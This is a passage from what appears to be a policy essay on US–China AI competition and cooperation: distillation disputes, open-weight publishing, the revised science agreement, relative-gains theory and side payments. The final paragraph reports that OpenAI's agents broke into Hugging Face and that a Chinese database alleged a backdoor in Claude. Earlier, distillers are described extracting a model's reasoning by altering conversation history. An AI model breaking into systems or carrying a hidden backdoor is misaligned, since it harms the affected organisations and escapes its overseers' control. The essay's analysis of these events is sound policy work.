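The two governments disagree about what belongs to the common pool. China's Commerce Ministry, in a statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), described distillation as a way for models to learn from one another. It pointed out that Chinese open models are available to American companies, and said that some of these companies had disclosed distilling many of them. On this view, Americans take from the pool and object only when Chinese developers do the same. The American agencies place a closed model's answers outside the pool because they treat them as a product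 that companies sell on conditions.

The Chinese argument doesn't account for the fact that Alibaba consented to others building on Qwen, while Anthropic gave no such consent for Claude. The American argument has a weakness too. Breaking a company's terms of use is a dispute between a seller and a customer, and it isn't obvious that every such breach is theft.

There may be room for agreement between these positions. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation in general but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, without making a specific commitment. The two governments could allow distillation itself but prohibit particular conduct, such as using false identities or getting around a company's safeguards. That would be a specific bargain with defined breaches, although China would still have to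 trust American companies' records or find a way to check them.

So far the response has come mainly from the companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning. Bessent had threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. Blocking distillers withholds only what the company objects to losing and doesn't affect other customers, unlike punishments that reduce the whole group's benefits. But if it slows Chinese releases, Americans who build on those models will also wait longer for new ones.

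### Whether openness depends on what others do

Chinese companies published more after 2022, even though American companies published less. This suggests that the Chinese companies had reasons other than reciprocity for publishing.

Commercial interest is the most obvious motive for publishing open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, as fast followers, gave up revenue by publishing their models but won trust and users around the world. They also had fewer chips and less money to serve paying customers. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Publishing a model lets users run it on their own machines at their own expense.

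An example shows why a follower might open its models while a leader keeps its own closed. Suppose each would keep 40% of its sales of access after releasing the weights.

| | Sales if closed | Sales if open | New business from openness | Result of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 10 | 4 | 9 | Gains 3 |
| Leader | 100 | 40 | 20 | Loses 40 |
| Follower after catching up | 50 | 20 | 9 | Loses 21 |

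The follower opens its model whatever anyone else does. The leader could accept a loss of 40 only if releasing its model brought it something from others that it would not get otherwise, but it can already download every open model without contributing one. Once the follower has caught up, it does better to close its models too. If Chinese companies release open models for this reason, they could stop once they catch up, even if American companies have done nothing to provoke the change.

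Nvidia's open models also fit the commercial explanation. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it gains when other people have good models to run on them.

Reciprocity may still play a role among Chinese laboratories. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example, and a laboratory that publishes its own methods can expect to benefit from others' in time. However, competition for users would produce the same pattern. The two explanations would be easier to distinguish if a leading Chinese developer closed its models while openness still benefited the others commercially. Developers with purely commercial motives would keep publishing, whereas those that had been reciprocating might gradually stop.

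Individual researchers also have their own motive to publish, because publishing builds their reputations. Fist and colleagues hope to use this motive, and suggest that employees of frontier companies press their managers to disclose more. Scientists may therefore feel an obligation to one another that their employers do not share.

The Chinese government could also end this openness. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. They would ban 14 and require licences for 26. Exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately, before the draft became final. Registration applies when a company licenses a technology abroad. That might include the free licence that comes with an open-weight model, but ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting such a model.

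The draft appeared five weeks after the Commerce Ministry had threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because the draft also covers solar cells and gene therapies. But in recent years the list has mostly contained technologies that give China leverage, such as rare-earth processing. Beijing cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded, but it could require a licence for each new release. It could then bargain over contributions that had been open, granting or refusing licences depending on what it got in return.

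### How the science agreement became more specific

The two governments have already narrowed their official scientific exchange in this way. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979. It calls for cooperation based on "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*, 2024) but does not oblige either side to undertake any particular project. Results become public unless the partners agree otherwise. Government agencies filled in the details through about 30 protocols and 40 further agreements on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion.

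For decades neither the United States nor China kept strict track of what it gave the other. CSIS credits their cooperation with a long study that has helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with influenza monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine. But Americans increasingly complained that the benefits were lopsided. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, but only 469 Americans were studying in China. Patent officials had found over 400 Chinese patents linked to joint projects that brought American companies no commercial benefit. China also reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines.

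These figures leave out part of the return, because many of the students worked in American laboratories and some stayed. Still, the complaints made it hard for Washington to renew the agreement unchanged. The two governments extended it for six months at a time from August 2023, let it lapse a year later, and signed a revised version on 13 December 2024. The revised agreement runs for five years from 27 August 2024.

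| | Before | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Government agencies, with encouragement for universities and other laboratories | Government agencies only |
| Subjects | Almost any field of research | Basic science, excluding critical and emerging technologies |
| Data | No special annex | An annex on transparency and reciprocity |
| Researchers | No equivalent terms | Neither side should arbitrarily detain them or stop them from leaving |

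The United States asked for the main changes to its renewed science and technology agreement with China. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists AI and semiconductors among the excluded technologies, and climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality among the subjects that remain. American agencies must also get clearance within their own government first for technological projects, according to *The revised US China science and technology agreement* (China IPR, 2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property.

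These terms move the agreement towards specific reciprocity. Each government now promises only what its own agencies do, so it is easier to see who has failed to deliver. Shared data is also easier to compare than general goodwill was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an American official who gave earthquake readings as an example, and two agencies could trade readings covering the same number of years and stations. But the agreement is still far from a full bargain. CSIS describes the annex as a mechanism that agencies can choose to use, and nothing fixes how much data either must provide.

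Some old quarrels could also return. China IPR notes that the revision does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents from joint work, so the United States still has no regular way to check its complaint about them. The English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations," but the Chinese text uses a word for rules of lower rank. China IPR warns that a Chinese ministry could use this wording to override the terms on sharing ownership. As with the "central storage" of Soviet warheads, the two sides may find out only later that they agreed to different things.

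The more specific terms have led to little new work. CSIS found government cooperation still highly constrained in 2025. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a Chinese account, describes continuing exchanges on health, the environment and education, as well as unofficial talks on AI, but on a narrower basis than before.

Scientists kept reading one another's papers even though the agreement left out AI. American export controls have long exempted research that scientists intend to publish. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces the exemption to a Reagan administration directive that treated open science as an American advantage even during the Cold War. The exemption allows Americans to work with Chinese colleagues as long as they accept no restrictions on publishing the results.

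In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed to bar the use of federal funds for research collaboration with "countries of concern". Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) cites The Washington Post's assessment that this would extend to every agency a ban that has applied to NASA since 2011. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the newspaper analysed were negative. The budget office planned to bring the rule into force in October but postponed it to December. Under the rule, American scientists with federal grants could still read Chinese papers and use their methods, but could lose funding for joint research with Chinese scientists.

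## Unequal capabilities and the number of players

American critics of the science agreement mostly complained that China was gaining more from it than the United States. A country can have this complaint even when an agreement makes it better off. Political scientists call a state's gains compared with its rival's "relative gains", and they have argued since the 1980s about how often the fear of a rival's larger gain prevents cooperation. AI looks like a hard case for cooperation because the United States leads, China is close behind, and few others compete at the frontier.

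### Why a state may refuse a profitable exchange

Realists think the lack of a world government makes states preoccupied with their own security. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that when insecure states could both gain by cooperating, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" His reason was that if the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

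Joseph Grieco developed this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which criticised Keohane, Axelrod and others who thought that reciprocity could sustain cooperation between self-interested states. In their games, each player cares only about its own points. Grieco replied that states also watch the gap between their own points and their partner's. He called states "defensive positionalists" because they all fear that others will get ahead of them, though they don't all want to come first. This fear is weaker between countries that never expect to fight each other, such as Canada and the United States.

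*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the rivalry coefficient. When ψ is above zero, a country that slows down to make its AI safer loses security if its rival does not slow down too. The paper concludes that both countries will put less effort into safety than would be best for the world.

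### How the number of states matters

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that states may care about relative gains but showed that this concern affects cooperation less as the number of competing states grows. To illustrate, suppose states A and B can make an exchange worth 6 points to A and 9 to B, and nobody else gains anything. A subtracts the average gain of all its rivals from its own, which amounts to a ψ of 1.

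| States in the system | Average gain of A's rivals | Value of the exchange to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | −3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |

With only two states, A refuses, although it would gain 6 points. With three or more, A accepts because it moves ahead of everyone except B, which it falls behind. Refusing can also leave A behind when other partners are available. In the three-state case, if C takes A's place, A gains nothing while its rivals gain an average of 7.5 points.

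The example assumes that A worries equally about every rival. Suppose instead that there are ten states but A gives 90% of the weight to B. B's gain then counts for 8.1 points against A's 6, and A refuses again. A refuses whenever B's share of the weight is more than two-thirds. Much of Washington's concern about AI is about China, so the presence of some 190 other countries may make little difference. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central.

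Critics also questioned how Snidal counted gains. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that states compare percentage gains and that new states usually come from the breakup of old ones. On those assumptions, relative gains can still block cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises.

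Percentage gains matter a great deal between a leader and a follower. If A has 10 units of compute and B has 2, as in the earlier example, an exchange that gives each one more unit increases A's stock by 10% and B's by 50%. Both gain the same amount, but A's lead shrinks from five to one to less than four to one.

### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin (1995) argued in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that relative gains matter in some conditions, depending on the number of major states and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. John Mearsheimer, the realist they were answering, had accepted that states worry less about relative gains when defence has the advantage, for instance when each side has nuclear forces that can survive a first strike.

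In AI, the corresponding question is whether the leader could use its systems to overpower everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if the leader could not, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the losers might catch up later. Nobody knows whether the leader could, so a government's sensitivity to relative gains depends largely on whether it believes this is possible.

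The U.S. government's view of the AI race has changed with the administration. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Biden administration saw AI as a race that the United States could lead but might never finish, much as China does. The Trump administration's 2025 plan treats it as a race to be won. A race without a finish line resembles a repeated game because there is always another round, whereas in a race with a finish line, a small lead today could decide the whole outcome.

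Keohane and Martin also distinguished the fear of cheating from disagreement over which deal to choose. States can usually cooperate in several ways that divide the benefits differently, and they may fail to agree on any of them. International institutions can help by recording who gained what and by making one solution stand out, as the GATT panel did in the poultry dispute.

Better information doesn't always calm a worried state, however. A joint count showing that China's compute was growing faster than America's would confirm American officials' fears. An institution can help if the fear is exaggerated or if the two sides can adjust the terms after seeing the count. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions can't help two states whose interests are completely opposed. The United States and China aren't in that position, because an AI catastrophe would harm them both.

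### The leader's case against equal restraint

Under an equal ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop advancing while the follower catches up. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to speed up to win.

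In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two reasons why China would want AI arms control. They say that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and that they expect it to cheat. They argue that US law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They say that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape the obligations.

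This record is a reason for caution, but it comes from trade. The arms-control violations Dodge and Hochberg describe are Germany's after the First World War and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. China's conduct under the current truce is also more mixed than they suggest. It has extended its mineral suspensions on time but, according to Bessent, has fallen short on some farm purchases.

Their point about the two legal systems is harder to answer, because it holds even if China is no more inclined to cheat than the United States. American courts, journalists and employees can all expose a breach. Suppose China would detect 90% of American violations and the United States only 60% of Chinese ones. With a continuation weight of 0.9 and no forgiveness, multiplying the weight by the detection rate gives 0.81 for American violations and 0.54 for Chinese ones. Tit-for-tat required this product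 to be at least two-thirds in the earlier example, so the same threat would deter the United States but not China. Inspecting China more than the United States could correct this, but China would probably regard the extra inspections as unfair and a cover for spying.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, with help from allies, while the United States develops AI as fast as it can. They cite estimates that Western control of these technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, in a section they note was largely written by Anthropic's Claude. They also admit that the current controls aren't enforced strictly enough. Smuggling would weaken their policy just as it would weaken a treaty, and neither denying China chips nor developing AI faster would protect Americans from an accident in an American laboratory.

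### The follower's fear of permanent second place

The follower can see a freeze as making its lower rank permanent, even if the leader sees it as prudent. This helps explain the suspicion of a trap that Sullivan described. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, similarly argues that export controls left Beijing to choose between indefinite American dominance in advanced technology and self-sufficiency, and that no amount of economic pressure was likely to make it accept American dominance.

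Chinese officials can also ask why they should make concessions to stop a race they say they are not running. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on building AI as capable as people in every field, while China is more interested in using AI in factories and robots. If so, the danger comes mainly from American companies, and the United States should restrain itself first.

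Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is behind by choice. Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. The Los Angeles Times reports a worry in Washington that Beijing will use its weaker position to get easier terms. American officials now believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization, so Washington has a reason to refuse such terms.

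VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China were hopelessly behind, it might settle for whatever the United States offered, and if the two were level, neither would give up a lead by accepting an equal limit. With the current gap, each can expect to do better by continuing to compete.

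A smaller capability gap might make equal terms easier to sign but harder to keep, since in Gan's model a pause can't hold as long when the sides are nearly equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the gap as essential to the choice of whether to pause. A country that is ahead may pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

### Side payments and unequal terms

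One side may have to compensate the other for joining an agreement, a possibility Aarne and Petrie consider in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). As before, an agreement is worth 1 to each country, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. In this example, winning is worth 1.5, a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The two countries' positions are then as follows.

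| | Expected value of racing | Value of the agreement | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.08 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Follower | 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |

The leader narrowly prefers racing to signing an agreement, but both sides would be better off with an agreement if the follower gave the leader between 0.08 and 0.73. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, racing would be worth only 0.96 to the leader, and it would sign without receiving anything.

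In this calculation the follower compensates the leader, because the follower has more to lose from a race. But Chinese negotiators are more likely to expect compensation for accepting a limit that the leader proposed, and American negotiators fear this. Even if both sides agreed on who should compensate whom, they would still have to agree on how much. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more each gains by holding out for better terms, so a long shadow of the future can delay an agreement, even though it would sustain the agreement once made.

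Grieco lists several side payments that worked in Europe. Italy and Ireland received subsidies for joining the European Monetary System, and West Germany helped offset the cost of keeping US troops there. Between 1968 and 1970, Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, which helped persuade Norway to support a proposed economic union, though the plan collapsed when Finland declined to sign. These countries weren't preparing to fight each other, so none of them had to worry much about how its partner would use the money. The United States would have to worry about how China used chips if it offered them as a side payment. Tariff relief or secure mineral supplies would strengthen the recipient's AI industry less directly.

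The two countries could also agree on unequal limits. In the earlier compute example, A expected to grow from 10 units to 20 and B from 2 to 6. If the agreement allowed A to stay at 10 and B to rise to 3, each would have half of what it expected. The ratio between them would be the same as without an agreement, so B would not lose the ground it had expected to gain. However, A would have to accept no growth while B grew by half. Both would also have to agree on a forecast, and B would have an incentive to exaggerate its expected growth.

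Inequality can also make an agreement easier to enforce. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, notes John Conybeare's argument that a weaker state is less tempted to cheat because it can be surer that the stronger one will retaliate. China's control of key minerals makes it less vulnerable to retaliation than most followers would be.

### Who counts as a player

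Milner points out that it is often unclear whether to count everyone who could cooperate, everyone who negotiates, or only those who finally agree. In frontier AI, the players could be two states, about two dozen laboratories, or everyone who can download a model.

Andrade estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the chips and model weights at the frontier, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade restrictions tried to influence in 2019. Those exporters found ways around the rules. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. Two governments can summon the heads of so few laboratories, so Andrade thinks that a rule written now would bind them, but that one written in five years might not.

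A rule is easier to negotiate and monitor when there are few players, as the arithmetic of errors in groups showed. But relative gains also matter most when there are few players, so the conditions that help two governments check an agreement can make them less willing to sign it. Laboratories also don't always do what their governments want. Andrade himself mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about its military use. Dodge and Hochberg report that customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had barred the country.

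Other states matter as well. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit chip production, the Netherlands and Taiwan would lose sales under a deal they had no part in. The United States would need their cooperation to keep its side of the deal, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

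Snidal's result is less encouraging for agreements of this kind, because adding states helps when two partners exchange benefits but not when they give something up. Suppose A and B each forgo 6 points of progress. If they are the only two states, neither falls behind. If a third state, C, forgoes nothing, A loses 3 points relative to the average of its rivals. If there are ten states and only A and B hold back, A loses more than 5. The agreement may still be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe, but each additional outsider able to continue increases the relative loss to A and B.

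Publishers of open-weight models are the hardest outsiders to bring into an agreement. Their models trail the frontier by months, so a limit on the leading laboratories would soon let them catch up, and anyone could build on what they released. Werbach suggests that the United States and China jointly study ways to trace open models or switch them off, though neither yet has a reliable method. He is also unsure whether the two countries will remain the only leading AI powers. An agreement that depends on their lead would have to let other countries join on terms those countries could accept.

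### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both countries are also organising their own groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership with friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it has since launched in Shanghai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that some people in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

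Groups like these could support diffuse reciprocity among their members. A country that refines minerals and one that makes chip tools both benefit from a secure supply chain, and neither has to match each shipment with an equal return. Members that don't fear each other also care less about who gains more. Two friendly states with a ψ of 0.2 would both accept the 6-and-9 exchange that two rivals had to reject, since it would be worth 4.2 points to A. Little public evidence yet shows how much the members of either group give one another.

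Dodge and Hochberg expect WAICO, the Chinese group, to let Beijing write the rules and to speed the flow of technology to China and its allies. They compare it with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. That programme gave countries nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes, but some of it ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison is a fair warning about sharing technology with military uses, and it also applies to American partnerships, since a chip sold to an ally can be diverted too.

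Cooperation between the groups may become harder as cooperation within them improves. If ten states each bargain for themselves, most can accept a partner's larger gain. If they form two blocs that each pool their members' gains, the comparison is again 6 points against 9, and the bloc gaining 6 refuses. The chip-making states would then have less freedom to deal with both sides, and each bloc might see the other's safety standard as an attempt to control it.

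Xiao describes how this distrust is already spreading. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model. But she also points to an exchange between the two countries that happened without any agreement. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them.
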